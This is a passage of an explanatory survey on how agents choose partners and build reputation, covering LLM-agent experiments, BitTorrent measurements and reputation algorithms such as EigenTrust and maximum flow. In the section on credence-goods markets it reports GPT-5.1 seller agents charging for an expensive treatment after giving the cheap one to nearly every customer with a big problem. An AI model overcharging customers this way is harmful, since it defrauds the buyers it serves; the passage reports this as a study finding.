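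The new memory only partly changed whom an agent contacted. Leonard kept writing to Mary even with Jacquelynn's memory, because its account still followed Mary's and it kept seeing Mary's posts. Across four agents that received another's memory, the choice of contacts moved on average about a third of the way towards the donor's. Alisch and colleagues warn that these agents came from a single world, and that some of the donors' contacts were simply the most active accounts. Still, the swap is good evidence that an agent's attachments depend heavily on its stored history, and that someone who replaces the history can redirect them.

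### Preferences without any history

Similar personalities did not predict which of these agents would become lasting partners. Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Birds of a Feather*, studied the role of personality in choosing partners with no shared history. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick one of six partners for a task, giving it only a short description of each partner's personality and a statement that all six had the same capability, speed and cost.

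In 150 trials, Haiku chose the conscientious partner 69% of the time, the open-minded one 22% and the anxious one 9%. It never chose the extraverted, agreeable or balanced partners. The open-minded partner got every creative job, and the conscientious one got nearly all the planning and problem-solving. In another 225 trials, Haiku had one of the personalities itself, and it chose partners like itself less often than it would have by chance.

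These choices have some basis. The conscientious partner's description included the phrase "reliably finishes what it starts", which is relevant to planning even if all the partners are equally capable. An agent that can pick only one partner will also pick the same one every time if it sees even a slight advantage. This would become a problem if the agent kept records. The agreeable partner never got a job in 375 trials, so an agent choosing this way would never find out whether it had been wrong about agreeable partners. Only the partners it favored at first would build records, and those records would then seem to confirm its first impression.

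### When loyalty is justified

Whether an agent should try someone new depends on how good its familiar partner is and how many jobs remain. Suppose it has learned that the familiar partner succeeds 60% of the time, and it knows nothing about a stranger, whose success rate could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Giving the stranger one job costs 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 successes on average. Half the time the stranger succeeds, which raises its estimate to 2/3, and the agent should switch. The expected gain is

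0.5 × (2/3 − 0.6) = 0.033 successes per later job,

so the trial pays for itself if more than three jobs remain.

If the familiar partner succeeds 90% of the time, the agent gives up an average of 0.4 successes by making the same trial, and the stranger has only a one-in-ten chance of being better. Even if one job revealed the stranger's exact success rate, the agent would gain an average of just 0.005 successes per later job, so it would need at least 80 more jobs to make up the loss. It is therefore reasonable for an agent to stay with an excellent partner even if it has hardly tried anyone else, but to stay with a mediocre one only when the work is almost finished.

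The same preference can be a sound inference in one setting and a bias in another. In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, returning to agents that had been helpful made sense until the useful passages went to other agents instead. Judging a stranger by its group is reasonable if the group's members behave alike and the agent knows nothing else about the stranger. It becomes a bias when the agent has the stranger's own record but ignores it, as the smallest models did in the experiment by Chen.

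An agent can miss a change in conditions when the change affects partners it no longer uses. One safeguard is to discount old evidence in the uncertainty bonus as well. Then n falls for each partner the agent hasn't used recently, and that partner's bonus grows. Eventually the agent tries these partners again, even if its favourite is still doing well. With a steep discount, the agent will notice changes quickly but use many jobs to recheck partners that are no better than before.

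## What selective partnering costs the whole system

Choosing partners selectively can hurt the whole network even when no agent makes a mistake such as staying with a poor partner. Some useful exchanges may never happen, and too many others may go to the same partner.

### Needs that don't match

The simplest case is the three-agent cycle from Feldman and colleagues, in which A needs B, B needs C and C needs A. If each act of help gives the recipient 7 and takes 1 from the helper, the three together forgo 18 when each helps only those that have helped it.

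The cycle meets the condition that Cohen called Pareto efficiency, since no two of the three could both gain by trading with each other. It isn't Pareto efficient in the economist's usual sense, because a three-way exchange would benefit all of them. *Bilateral and Multilateral Exchanges for Peer-Assisted Content Distribution* (Aperjis, Johari and Freedman, 2011) studies this difference in general by comparing trading in pairs with a market where users earn a virtual currency by uploading and can spend it with anyone. It proves that every equilibrium of the market is Pareto efficient. An equilibrium of pairwise trading is efficient only if the market could have produced the same allocation.

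Mutual needs can be very rare. Suppose each of 100 agents needs something from one other agent, chosen at random. If A needs B, the chance that B also needs A is 1 in 99, or about 1%. On average, only about one of the 100 agents has a partner it can trade with.

One remedy is to trade in rings, in which each agent serves the next. Anagnostakis and Greenwald proposed in *Exchange-Based Incentive Mechanisms for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing* that peers give priority to requests from those who can serve them at the same time, and they designed a search for longer rings. Eidenbenz, Locher and colleagues studied the same idea within swarms. In the example above, however, rings of three add only about one agent. Rings of all lengths together include about 12 of the 100, so even a perfect search would leave most agents with no trade.

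It helps much more if each agent has several needs. In the next table, each of the 100 agents needs something from k others.

| Needs per agent (k) | Chance that a given need is mutual | Chance that an agent can trade with someone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 66% |
| 20 | 20% | 99% |

Aperjis and colleagues found a similar effect when they applied their model to BitTorrent data. Pairwise trading could be much less efficient than the market, but over 96% of users could trade in pairs if each shared at least ten files. Pairwise trading also works better when demand concentrates on a few popular files, and a BitTorrent swarm is the extreme case because everyone in it wants the same file.

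### Pairs that rarely meet again

Partners' needs also have to match over time. *A Sybilproof Indirect Reciprocity Mechanism for Peer-to-Peer Networks* points out that a peer that helped another last week may want nothing from it now. The paper also states that direct reciprocity is slow to take hold, or fails, unless the network of contributions is dense, meaning roughly that many pairs of peers have exchanged something.

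It credits this claim to *Incentives for Cooperation in Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Lai, Feldman and colleagues, 2003), which found that incentives based only on an agent's own records failed in simulations as the population grew. The two statements are compatible. If each agent makes a fixed number of requests, a larger population spreads them over more pairs, so a smaller share of pairs has any record. But the original result concerns population size and comes from simulations of particular rules, so it doesn't establish a general threshold for density.

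In the 2004 simulations by largely the same group, cooperation held up better with 60 agents than with 120 because the same pairs met more often. Each agent sent one request per round, so it approached any given agent about once every 59 rounds with 60 agents and once every 119 rounds with 120.

Even the smaller group missed more than a third of the possible benefit, although every agent that always refused had disappeared. Feldman and colleagues attribute the shortfall to mismatched needs. Agent A might ask agent B for help twice before B asked A for anything. B would then turn A down, although both were willing to help.

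Repeated meetings were rare in real file sharing too. In *One hop Reputations for Peer to Peer File Sharing Workloads*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues tracked more than 55,000 BitTorrent swarms during August 2007. Even assuming that nobody ever left a swarm, over 91.5% of the pairs of peers that met in one swarm did not meet in another that month. If peers stayed for eight hours, the chance of a second meeting was below 1%. Under both assumptions, the chance of meeting again was below the 1/7 that makes helping worthwhile in the file-sharing version of the donation game.

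A peer that has finished its download therefore has little to gain by continuing to share. In an earlier round of measurements, swarms delivered no data 25% of the time. Piatek and colleagues estimated that if peers had stayed for a week instead of a day, the number of available copies would typically have tripled. About 97% of peers were connected either directly or through one of the 2,000 most popular peers, so a third party could often have vouched for a stranger.

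### How BitTorrent peers sort themselves by speed

Selective partnering also affects how resources are divided among the agents that do trade. BitTorrent peers upload mainly to the neighbours that send them data fastest, so fast peers should end up serving one another. Legout, Liogkas and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Clustering and Sharing Incentives in BitTorrent Systems* by running private swarms on PlanetLab and recording every peer's decisions.

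Their main experiment had 40 downloaders, one seed and a 113 MB file. They capped uploads at 20 kB/s for 13 slow peers, 50 kB/s for 14 medium peers, and 200 kB/s for 13 fast peers and the seed. All the downloaders joined at once and left as soon as they finished.

Over 13 runs, peers gave most of their rate-assigned slots to others in their own speed class. When classes mixed, the slower side often gave more than it got. Slow peers served medium ones in these slots for about 502,000 seconds in total, while medium peers served slow ones for only 274,000.

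The fast peers gained from this sorting. They left after about 15 minutes, soon after the seed had sent out its first full copy, while medium and especially slow peers took much longer. The clusters left little upload capacity unused for most of the download. But when the fast peers left, the swarm lost 73% of the downloaders' capacity.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the stakes. In each case below, the seed divides its upload evenly among all 40 peers.

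| | Each class trades only within itself | Everyone shares all capacity equally |
|---|---|---|
| Slow peer | 25 kB/s, 77 minutes | 94 kB/s, 21 minutes |
| Medium peer | 55 kB/s, 35 minutes | 94 kB/s, 21 minutes |
| Fast peer | 205 kB/s, about 10 minutes | 94 kB/s, 21 minutes |

The real swarm was between the two. Slow peers received some data from faster ones through random slots, and they got more of the seed's upload capacity once the faster peers had left.

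The clusters disappeared when Legout and colleagues halved the seed's speed to 100 kB/s. New pieces entered the swarm so slowly that the fast peers copied each one among themselves almost at once and then needed nothing more from one another. They therefore gave their slots to slower peers, which still needed pieces. The slower peers sent data back to the fast peers, since nobody else sent them data so quickly, and this kept them from forming clusters of their own.

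Nearly all peers then finished at about the same time, soon after the seed had sent a full copy. Fast peers still uploaded the most but no longer finished earlier as a result, while slower peers benefited from their help. The swarm still used its capacity fairly well, except when the seed uploaded at only 20 kB/s, because peers then had too few new pieces to pass on.

All the peers in these experiments followed the protocol. A self-interested fast peer in a swarm with a slow seed would have a reason to upload less. Legout and colleagues expected free riders to lower the use of capacity, and they advise publishers to provide a seed at least as fast as the fastest downloaders.

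Uploading was also rewarded much less in public swarms. When Piatek and colleagues joined more than 13,000 of them in early 2007, raising their contribution from 1 to 100 KB/s typically only doubled their download speed. A peer that contributed 100 KB/s received a median of 14 KB/s. In the private swarm, a fast peer had 12 others like it, all present from the start. About half of the public swarms had at least as many seeds as downloaders, and seeds often serve peers regardless of how much those peers contribute. The private experiments show that BitTorrent's rule can sort peers and reward the fast ones, but the conditions in those experiments were probably uncommon in public swarms.

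### When customers crowd onto one seller

Partner choice can divide a network into clusters, but it can also draw nearly everyone to a single partner. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) observed this concentration in simulated markets for credence goods. These are services such as car repairs, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs.

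Each market had four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1. In every round, each buyer had a big or a small problem, and each seller posted prices for two treatments, a cheap one that fixed only small problems and an expensive one that fixed both. Buyers saw the prices and picked a seller or stayed out. The seller then chose the treatment and could charge for the expensive one after providing the cheap one. Each market ran for 16 rounds, and each set of conditions had 15 markets.

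The table gives the average number of customers per seller, excluding sellers with none. In the middle column, the sellers' labels changed every round, so buyers couldn't tell who had served them before. The human figures come from an earlier laboratory experiment with nearly the same design.

| What the sellers were told to aim for | Buyers can't recognise sellers | Buyers can recognise sellers |
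|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.03 | 3.10 |
| Their own payoff | 3.19 | 2.70 |
| Fairness | 3.90 | 2.90 |
| The highest total payoff | 3.48 | 3.14 |
| (Human participants) | 1.54 | 1.54 |

When sellers had no stated aim and buyers couldn't recognise them, about three buyers entered per round, and they nearly always went to the same seller. That seller was no more honest than those in the human experiment. Sellers in this condition gave the cheap treatment to practically every customer with a big problem, while human sellers gave it to 73% of such customers.

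This concentration also appeared when buyers had no way to return to a particular seller, so loyalty can't explain it. Erlei and Meub link it to price competition. The buyers were copies of one model looking at the same four price lists, and they tended to make the same choice. Buyers that could recognise sellers spread their purchases more evenly across them in three of the four rows above, and in all four rows of a second set of markets where sellers couldn't charge for a treatment they hadn't provided. This may be because each buyer had a different history with the sellers. Private records may therefore concentrate trade less than information that every agent sees and interprets the same way.

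Unlike the sellers in these markets, most real providers can't serve any number of customers at once, so crowding leads to queues. In a model by Suri, Toth and Zhou, a host's response time is proportional to the number of users connected to it divided by its speed. Suppose 12 agents choose between two hosts, A and B, and A is three times as fast as B. A's response time in minutes is its number of users divided by 3, and B's is its number of users.

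If the agents can see the current queues, nine settle on A and three on B. Everyone waits three minutes, and no agent would gain by switching. If they instead choose the host with the better record for speed, all 12 go to A and wait four minutes while B is idle. If all of them then notice that B is free and switch together, they wait 12 minutes. Each agent's record of the hosts is accurate, but it doesn't include what the other agents are about to do.

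Crowding also makes failures more serious. Suppose each of four providers is out of action 5% of the time, independently of the others. Each customer loses service 5% of the time whether customers spread out or all use one provider, but if they all use one, they all lose service at once. If they are spread over all four, they all lose service at once less than 0.001% of the time, and the working providers may have room for customers of a failed one. The slow seed in the BitTorrent experiments shows the same dependence on one provider. Because it was the only source of new pieces, it limited the download speed of the fastest peers as well as the slowest.

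Providers without customers also can't build a record. In the market where sellers had no stated aim, about three of the four sellers had no customers in a typical round. A newcomer there could compete by posting a lower price, but where agents choose by past exchanges alone, even a good newcomer has nothing to offer in place of a record.

Feldman and colleagues avoided this problem partly through the design of their simulations. Their selective agents kept short lists of agents they had helped or been helped by, and sent requests to agents on these lists. The researchers assumed that any agent could fulfil a given request only 30% of the time, to keep the population from splitting into many very small groups. Their finding that selective partnering sustains cooperation in large populations therefore applies to agents that often have to look beyond their lists.

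### What stable partners save

Small groups of regular partners also have advantages. An agent that divides 100 exchanges evenly among four partners deals with each of them 25 times, compared with about once if it had 99 partners. Direct reciprocity needs that repetition. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) argues that fixed networks with few ties per member make direct reciprocity possible, because the same individuals keep meeting and have fewer histories to remember. In its model, cooperation spreads from a small minority most easily on such networks.

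This is consistent with the claim that direct reciprocity needs a dense network, because the two arguments rest on different assumptions about what agents need. When a few neighbours can supply everything an agent wants, having few ties gives each pair more exchanges, but an agent that needs something different each time often can't get it from those neighbours and needs ties to many others.

Peers with regular partners also spend less time searching. A BitTorrent peer tries a new random neighbour every 30 seconds. If it has 80 neighbours and only two match its speed, it will take about 20 minutes on average to try one of those two, unless one of them tries it first. Legout and colleagues suggest that the tracker, which already introduces peers to one another, could also report their upload speeds. Peers might lie about their speed, so under this proposal they would temporarily refuse any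 neighbour that sends data much more slowly than it reported.

Checking partners' work can take even more effort than searching for partners. Under the beta estimate, an agent needs to see a partner complete about 28 jobs without a failure to be 95% sure that the partner succeeds more than 90% of the time. If the agent checks every job, it needs 112 checks for four partners and 2,772 for 99. In the market for language-model computing that Lin and Zhang propose, a check costs about as much as the job. An agent there could reasonably pass over a slightly better stranger to avoid paying for another 28 checks.

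### How to measure the balance

One way to compare these savings with the losses is to run the same agents and the same needs under different rules for choosing partners, and to calculate for each rule

net benefit = value of the needs met − cost of serving them − cost of searching and checking − cost of waiting.

The rules should include selection by past exchanges, random choice, and assignment by a planner that knows everyone's needs and capacities. Comparing selection with random choice shows how much selective partnering gains, and comparing it with the planner shows how much the system still loses. Feldman and colleagues report a simple measure of this type, the average payoff out of 6, but it leaves out searching, checking and waiting.

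A total can hide large differences between agents, so the comparison also needs results for each group, such as download times for slow and fast peers. It should also test changes partway through. Removing the busiest provider would show how much the other agents depend on it, and adding a capable newcomer would show how long it takes to get its first job.

Agents must also be free to change how much they contribute. If contributions are fixed, as they were in the experiments by Legout and colleagues, equal sharing looks better than it should, because fast peers can't respond to losing their reward. Suppose fast peers responded to equal sharing by cutting their uploads from 200 to 20 kB/s, the same as the slow peers. Everyone would then receive about 36 kB/s and finish in 54 minutes. Slow peers would still finish sooner than if they traded only among themselves, which would take 77 minutes.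 Medium peers would be worse off, since they could finish in 35 minutes by trading with one another.

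## Reputation: using other agents' experience

Agents in a large network seldom have their own records of the agents that ask them for help, so indirect reciprocity works there only if they can learn how a stranger has treated others. A reputation is an assessment of an agent based on the experience of several agents.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, modelled reputation as a score that starts at 0, rises by a point when a player helps and falls by a point when the player refuses. A player with threshold k helps anyone whose score is at least k. In one simulation, 100 players took part in 125 random pairings per generation, so the same two players almost never met twice. Players with higher payoffs had more offspring. By generation 166, every player had a threshold of 0, so they all helped anyone whose score wasn't negative.

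The result was less stable when offspring sometimes adopted a random strategy. Players that helped everyone spread by chance among the players that discriminated, because both kinds help everyone when there is nobody to refuse. Once the unconditional helpers were common enough, players that never helped could exploit them and take over, until discriminating players returned and the cycle began again.

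### When an agent refuses a known free rider

Image scoring also penalizes agents for refusals that the rule itself requires, as *Tit for Tattling* (2022) points out. Suppose F is a known free rider with a negative score, and A, whose score is 0, refuses to help F. A has followed the rule, but its score falls to −1. B then refuses to help A because A's score is negative, and B loses a point too. One free rider can set off a chain of refusals among agents that are all trying to cooperate.

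Other rules also consider whom the agent helped or refused. The table gives the reputation an agent earns under four of them.

| What the agent did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good agent | good | good | good | good |
| Refused a good agent | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped a free rider | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refused a free rider | bad | good | good | bad |

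Image scoring is a first-order rule because it depends only on the deed. The other three are second-order rules, which also depend on the recipient's reputation. A third-order rule adds the agent's own earlier reputation.

*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) explains how many such rules are possible. A third-order rule judges an agent good or bad in eight situations (two possible deeds, two reputations for the agent and two for the recipient), so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways of judging. An agent's decision to help can depend on the two reputations, which gives 2⁴ = 16 ways of acting. Researchers have identified eight of the 4,096 combinations, known as the "leading eight", that keep cooperation stable against agents that act differently. Simple standing and stern judging are among them. All eight let a good agent refuse to help a bad one without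 losing its good reputation.

Mistakes make this exemption more important. *A tale of two defectors* showed that image scoring can't sustain cooperation once agents make errors, while a standing rule can. If A accidentally fails to help B, others may refuse A in return, and image scoring then lowers their scores too. Agents can also learn the better rules. In simulations in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), learning agents that began by refusing everyone converged to each of the leading eight.

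However, second-order rules need more information. To judge A's refusal, B has to know that the recipient was F and what reputation F had at the time, which depends on whom F had refused. If B hasn't heard about F, it can't tell a justified refusal from exploitation.

Agents may be able to do without this information if they can choose whom to help. In the simulations by Roberts, choice raised cooperation under image scoring and also removed the advantage of standing:

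| Share of decisions that were cooperative | Recipient assigned | Recipient chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 52% | 96% |
| Standing | 85% | 96% |

The problem rarely comes up when an agent can pick a recipient with a good score, because it then seldom has to refuse anyone. A BitTorrent peer with more requests than upload slots can choose in this way. But an agent whose only request comes from a free rider must still help or refuse.

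### What shared records gain

The decision rule of Feldman and colleagues, which ignores refusals, doesn't penalize justified ones. It depends on an agent's generosity, defined as

services provided / services consumed.

If A refuses F, neither number changes, because the rule counts only the services an agent provides. Serving F would improve A's record.

An agent deciding whether to help compares the requester's generosity with its own. If the requester has provided eight services and consumed ten, its generosity is 0.8. An agent with a generosity of 1 rates the requester at 0.8/1 = 0.8, while an agent with a generosity of 0.8 rates it at 0.8/0.8 = 1. Without this comparison, two cooperative agents that had each taken slightly more than they gave could start refusing each other.

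The standard simulation ran for 1,000 rounds with 100 agents. At the start, a third of them always helped, a third always refused, and a third followed the generosity rule. Agents sometimes switched to whichever strategy seemed to earn the most. If an agent left, a newcomer with the same strategy took its place.

With private records and random partners, cooperation had nearly disappeared in a group of 120. When agents shared their records, the average payoff approached the maximum of 6 whatever the population size. One agent's experience with a partner informed everyone, so repeated meetings no longer mattered.

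Shared records also worked at higher turnover, until about 10% of the population was leaving every round. Private records had worked only when turnover was moderate, even when agents returned to familiar partners.

These figures are for an ideal record, in which every agent knew about every exchange and nobody lied. A real network would need to store and distribute that information, and Feldman and colleagues suggest spreading it across the agents' own machines.

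### Treating strangers as earlier strangers behaved

Even a complete shared record contains no information about a newcomer. Feldman and colleagues tested three policies for dealing with strangers in a population where agents that always refused took a new name after every exchange.

Always helping strangers failed completely, because the refusers could collect help under each new name. Always refusing strangers worked with shared records, but only if some agents initially helped everyone, which let others see who was cooperative. It failed with private records, because no two strangers ever started cooperating.

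The third policy was to help a stranger with probability

r = services strangers have provided / services strangers have consumed.

Each agent stores only the ratio r. When it updates r, it assumes that the ratio comes from ten past services, so an r of 1 means five provided and five consumed. One more service to a stranger lowers the ratio to 5/6, or 0.83. Two more lower it to 0.60, and if a stranger then provides a service, it rises to 0.76. Eighteen unreturned services in a row would lower it from 1 to about 0.1.

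With shared records, this adaptive policy did as well as always refusing strangers until turnover became very high. It did much better than always refusing them when records were private, because it let cooperation start. But honest newcomers suffer for what others did. If the last 18 services went to cheats, the next honest stranger has only a one-in-ten chance of help, although it can improve the chances of later strangers by providing services.

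### EigenTrust: weighting opinions by reputation

Sharing records also gives agents a reason to lie. In another simulation by Feldman and colleagues, some agents always refused to help and claimed that others like them had each provided 100 services. Cooperation failed at every population size because the other agents believed these claims and served the liars.

One defence is to give more weight to reports from agents that themselves have a good reputation. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina apply this idea to file-sharing networks in which some peers supply fake or damaged files. They assume that trust is transitive, meaning that a peer that provides good files will probably also rate others honestly.

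Each peer i starts with its own record of peer j,

s_ij = satisfactory downloads − unsatisfactory downloads.

It replaces negative values with 0 and divides by the total, so that its opinions of all other peers add up to 1:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0).

This division limits a peer's influence, since no peer can give another a score of a million, but it also removes information. A peer that supplied ten bad files gets 0, the same as a peer i has never met. The scores are also relative, so two peers with equal scores could both be excellent or both be mediocre.

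In this example, A, B and C have downloaded files from one another.

| Downloader | Opinion of A | Opinion of B | Opinion of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 good, 2 bad: 0.75 | 2 good: 0.25 |
| B | 4 good: 1 | – | 1 good, 3 bad: 0 |
| C | no downloads: 0 | 5 good: 1 | – |

To learn about peer k, peer i can ask the peers it knows and weight each answer by its opinion of the peer that gave it:

t_ik = Σ_j c_ij × c_jk.

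It can then ask their acquaintances in the same way, and so on. Under fairly general conditions, repeating this produces the same scores whichever peer begins. These scores form the principal eigenvector of the table of opinions, which gives the algorithm its name.

The calculation can also be pictured as a walk through the network. At each peer, the walker picks the next one with a probability equal to the current peer's opinion of it. A peer's score is the share of time the walker spends there. If a group of cheats recommend only one another, a walker that reaches the group never leaves, and the group eventually has the whole score.

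Kamvar and colleagues prevent this by choosing a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers. At each step, the walker jumps to a pre-trusted peer with probability a. The full formula is

new score of j = (1 − a) × Σ_i (c_ij × old score of i) + a × p_j,

where p_j is j's share of the pre-trust. If A is the only pre-trusted peer and a is 0.2, the three scores are

- A = 0.8 × B + 0.2
- B = 0.8 × (0.75 × A + C)
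- C = 0.8 × 0.25 × A

Each round uses the scores from the round before. The calculation starts with the whole score at A.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

After the seventh round, the scores no longer change to two decimal places. C scores low because only A recommends it, and A gives C just a quarter of its trust. B passes no trust to C because of its bad downloads from C, but those downloads don't lower C's score directly.

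To see how much the pre-trusted peers help, suppose honest peers give 2% of their trust to a group of cheats that recommend only one another. Without pre-trusted peers, the group ends up with the whole score. If a is 0.2 and none of the pre-trusted peers belongs to the group, its share S satisfies

S = 0.8 × (S + 0.02 × (1 − S)),

so S is about 7.4%. The group still gets more than three times the share that honest peers gave it, but it no longer dominates.

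#### Storing and using the scores

Each peer stores its own ratings, but it can't be trusted to compute its own score. EigenTrust assigns this to several other peers, called score managers, and settles disagreements among them by majority vote. A mathematical function of the peer's identifier selects the score managers, so a peer can't choose its own. Users have to believe that the pre-trusted peers and most of each peer's score managers are honest. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled quickly, in fewer than ten rounds.

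A newcomer starts with a score of 0, so it would never get a chance to prove itself if everyone downloaded only from the highest-scoring peer available. In simulations with 20 honest peers, that policy also led one peer to supply nearly all downloads of the files it had. It was a different peer in each run, so its lead was largely accidental. Kamvar and colleagues instead choose peers with probability proportional to their scores and reserve a 10% chance for peers with a score of 0. With this method, the busiest peer handled only 8% of downloads, and the network avoided fake files just as well.

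They also simulated 63 honest peers, three of them pre-trusted, alongside varying numbers of cheats that supplied only fake files and recommended one another. When 40% of all peers were cheats, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Some of that 10% came from honest peers, which mistakenly supplied a bad file 5% of the time.

### Maximum flow: limiting standing by real exchanges

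Feldman and colleagues use a method that needs no pre-trusted peers. It treats past services as pipes, each as wide as the amount of service provided. An agent's standing with a judge depends on the maximum flow, which is the most that could flow from the agent to the judge through these pipes.

Suppose A is judging D, which it has never dealt with, but both have exchanged services with B and C.

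| Path | First service | Second service | Most that can flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| D to A through B | D gave B 10 | B gave A 4 | 4 |
| D to A through C | D gave C 3 | C gave A 6 | 3 |
| A to D through B | A gave B 5 | B gave D 9 | 5 |
| A to D through C | A gave C 8 | C gave D 5 | 5 |

The narrowest pipe limits each path. D has therefore indirectly provided A with 4 + 3 = 7 units, and A has indirectly provided D with 5 + 5 = 10. A's assessment of D is

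min(flow from D to A / flow from A to D, 1) = 7/10 = 0.7.

If B reports that D gave it 1,000 units when D gave it only 10, the flow through B is still 4, because B has given A only 4. If D and a friend each report that the other provided 1,000 units, nothing changes, because the friend has never served A, B or C. An agent can gain standing with A only through agents that have provided something to A or to A's partners.

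Maximum flow worked against the agents that falsely credited one another with 100 services. It kept cooperation high in populations where the simple shared record had failed, and it worked in larger populations than private records did.

But the method takes a lot of computing. Each agent needs the network's records of who served whom. In the worst case, doubling the number of agents makes each calculation take eight times as long. Feldman and colleagues limited the average running time, so the calculation sometimes missed a connection. Cooperation then declined as the population grew.

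Tribler, a real BitTorrent file-sharing client, also used maximum flow in its reputation system, BarterCast, which Delaviz Aghbolagh (2013) describes in *A Robust Distributed Reputation Mechanism for Peer-to-Peer Systems*. Peers send one another records of how much they have uploaded and downloaded, and each builds its own map of exchanges from the messages it receives. A peer therefore needs to store only the information it has received, but two peers may have different maps.

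According to *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2022), BarterCast bases its score on the difference between the two flows, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A newcomer starts at 0. In the example above, the difference is 7 − 10 = −3, so D would score below a newcomer even though it has provided 13 units of service. D could improve its score with A by returning under a new name. Feldman and colleagues' ratio gives a newcomer no score, because both flows are 0, so they need a separate policy for strangers.

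### One score for everyone or one for each judge

EigenTrust gives each peer a single global score that all peers use. Maximum flow produces personal scores, so D might have a score of 0.7 with A and none with an agent in another part of the network. Personal scores are harder for distant strangers to inflate, but they are less useful to an agent that has received little from anyone, because hardly anything can flow to it. A global score is more useful to agents that have had few exchanges, since they can rely on everyone else's experience.

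Feldman and colleagues argue that collusion defeats any system in which everyone agrees on an agent's reputation. EigenTrust's results suggest that this claim is too strong, since its global scores held up against a large group of cheats. Its protection comes from the pre-trusted peers, because everyone in effect judges the network from those peers' point of view. If C were the pre-trusted peer in the three-peer example instead of A, C's score would be 0.27 instead of 0.10, with no change in anyone's behaviour. An agent could get a personal score from the same formula by naming itself as the only pre-trusted peer.

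The two approaches can also be combined. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that a peer take a weighted average of the global scores and its own opinions:

personal score = d × global score + (1 − d) × own opinion,

with d between 0 and 1. The peer could then avoid a partner that treats it badly but serves everyone else well.

### One-hop reputations

Piatek and colleagues designed a personal score that takes less work to compute than maximum flow. It allows only one intermediary between the judge and the agent being judged, typically one of the very popular peers that linked most BitTorrent users.

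If A has dealt with B before, it uses only its own record. If it hasn't, A and B compare lists of up to 2,000 well-connected peers and look for ones they have in common. For each shared intermediary I, A multiplies two ratios:

- what A has received from I, or from others on I's recommendation, divided by what A has given in the same ways
- what B has given to I, or to others on I's recommendation, divided by what B has received in the same ways

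Suppose A has received 30 MB through its relationship with I and given 20 MB, and B has given 40 MB and received 50 MB. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.8, and their product, 1.2, is B's value to A. If there are several intermediaries, A averages the results from at most ten of them. In the default design, A serves B if the average is above 0.9.

A has to believe what the intermediary I says about B's contributions, and I signs its statements so that B can't forge them. But the first ratio depends on A's own dealings, so A gives little weight to an intermediary that has done little for it.

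Peers gain standing with an intermediary by serving it, but the 2,000 most popular peers accounted for only 1.6% of total demand, so serving them would have earned too little credit to cover everyone else's exchanges. Intermediaries therefore record each byte they receive as 100 bytes of credit. This also gives other peers a reason to serve intermediaries first, which rewards the intermediaries for keeping the records.

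Piatek and colleagues used their data on real BitTorrent swarms to test whether there would be enough intermediaries. Over 99% of randomly chosen pairs of peers had at least one in common, and the median pair had 83. A peer that helped a stranger would typically meet most of the same intermediaries again within a few hundred exchanges and could then use the credit. Direct repayment would have taken tens of thousands of exchanges, if it came at all.

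A newcomer has no credit, but it can identify the useful intermediaries after contacting a few dozen peers. To earn credit, it then has to serve one of them or a peer that already has credit with one. Until it does, it depends on other peers' spare capacity.

The researchers also tested the software with 100 peers on PlanetLab. The peers exchanged one file to build up records, then downloaded another. The median download took 766 seconds, compared with 972 for standard BitTorrent, and about three quarters of the peers finished sooner. Downloads improved because the original source could identify the fast peers and send them data first. The test shows that shared experience helps agents find good partners, but not whether the credit would persuade users to contribute more.

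### TrustFlow: a separate reputation for each subject

All these methods combine an agent's whole record into one score, which can hide differences between its skills. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) adapts the repeated averaging in EigenTrust and in PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, to marketplaces where agents delegate tasks to one another. It gives each agent a list of 384 numbers that represents its reputation across subjects. The system converts each search request into the same form and ranks agents by how well their reputations match it.

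When one agent delegates a task to another, it passes on some of its reputation, but only as far as that reputation is relevant to the task. Suppose a medical agent has a reputation of 0.9 in medicine and 0.2 in law, and hires another agent for legal work. In one version of TrustFlow, the 0.2 in law counts towards the hired agent's reputation and the 0.9 in medicine does not. With a single overall score, the hired agent would benefit from the medical agent's reputation in medicine.

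An agent's new reputation is

0.85 × reputation passed on by the agents that hired it + 0.15 × a starting value + outside evidence.

The starting value comes from the agent's public description and other content, and the outside evidence can include endorsements or a reputation on another platform. Newcomers fare better than under EigenTrust because they can appear in search results before anyone has hired them. But the system has to rely on what agents publish about themselves until it has better evidence.

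TrustFlow also needs more detailed records than the earlier methods. It stores which agents hired which others, how often, whether they paid, and what the work was about. If the content of an exchange is private, TrustFlow estimates its subject from the two agents' profiles and gives the exchange less weight.

Seliuchenko tested the system with ten search requests on 50 simulated agents in eight fields. A result counted as correct if the agent's main field matched the request. With 70 exchanges whose content was known, 68% of the top five results were correct. Adding 612 private exchanges raised this to 78%. The difference is only five results out of 50, so the test is too small to distinguish reliably between similar versions of the method.

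A bigger weakness is that the test measures whether the system finds an agent in the right field, not whether that agent does good work. The agents' own descriptions contribute to their reputations, so the system could score well even if the record of past exchanges added little. Seliuchenko doesn't compare TrustFlow with a search based on descriptions alone, which would help show how much that record adds.

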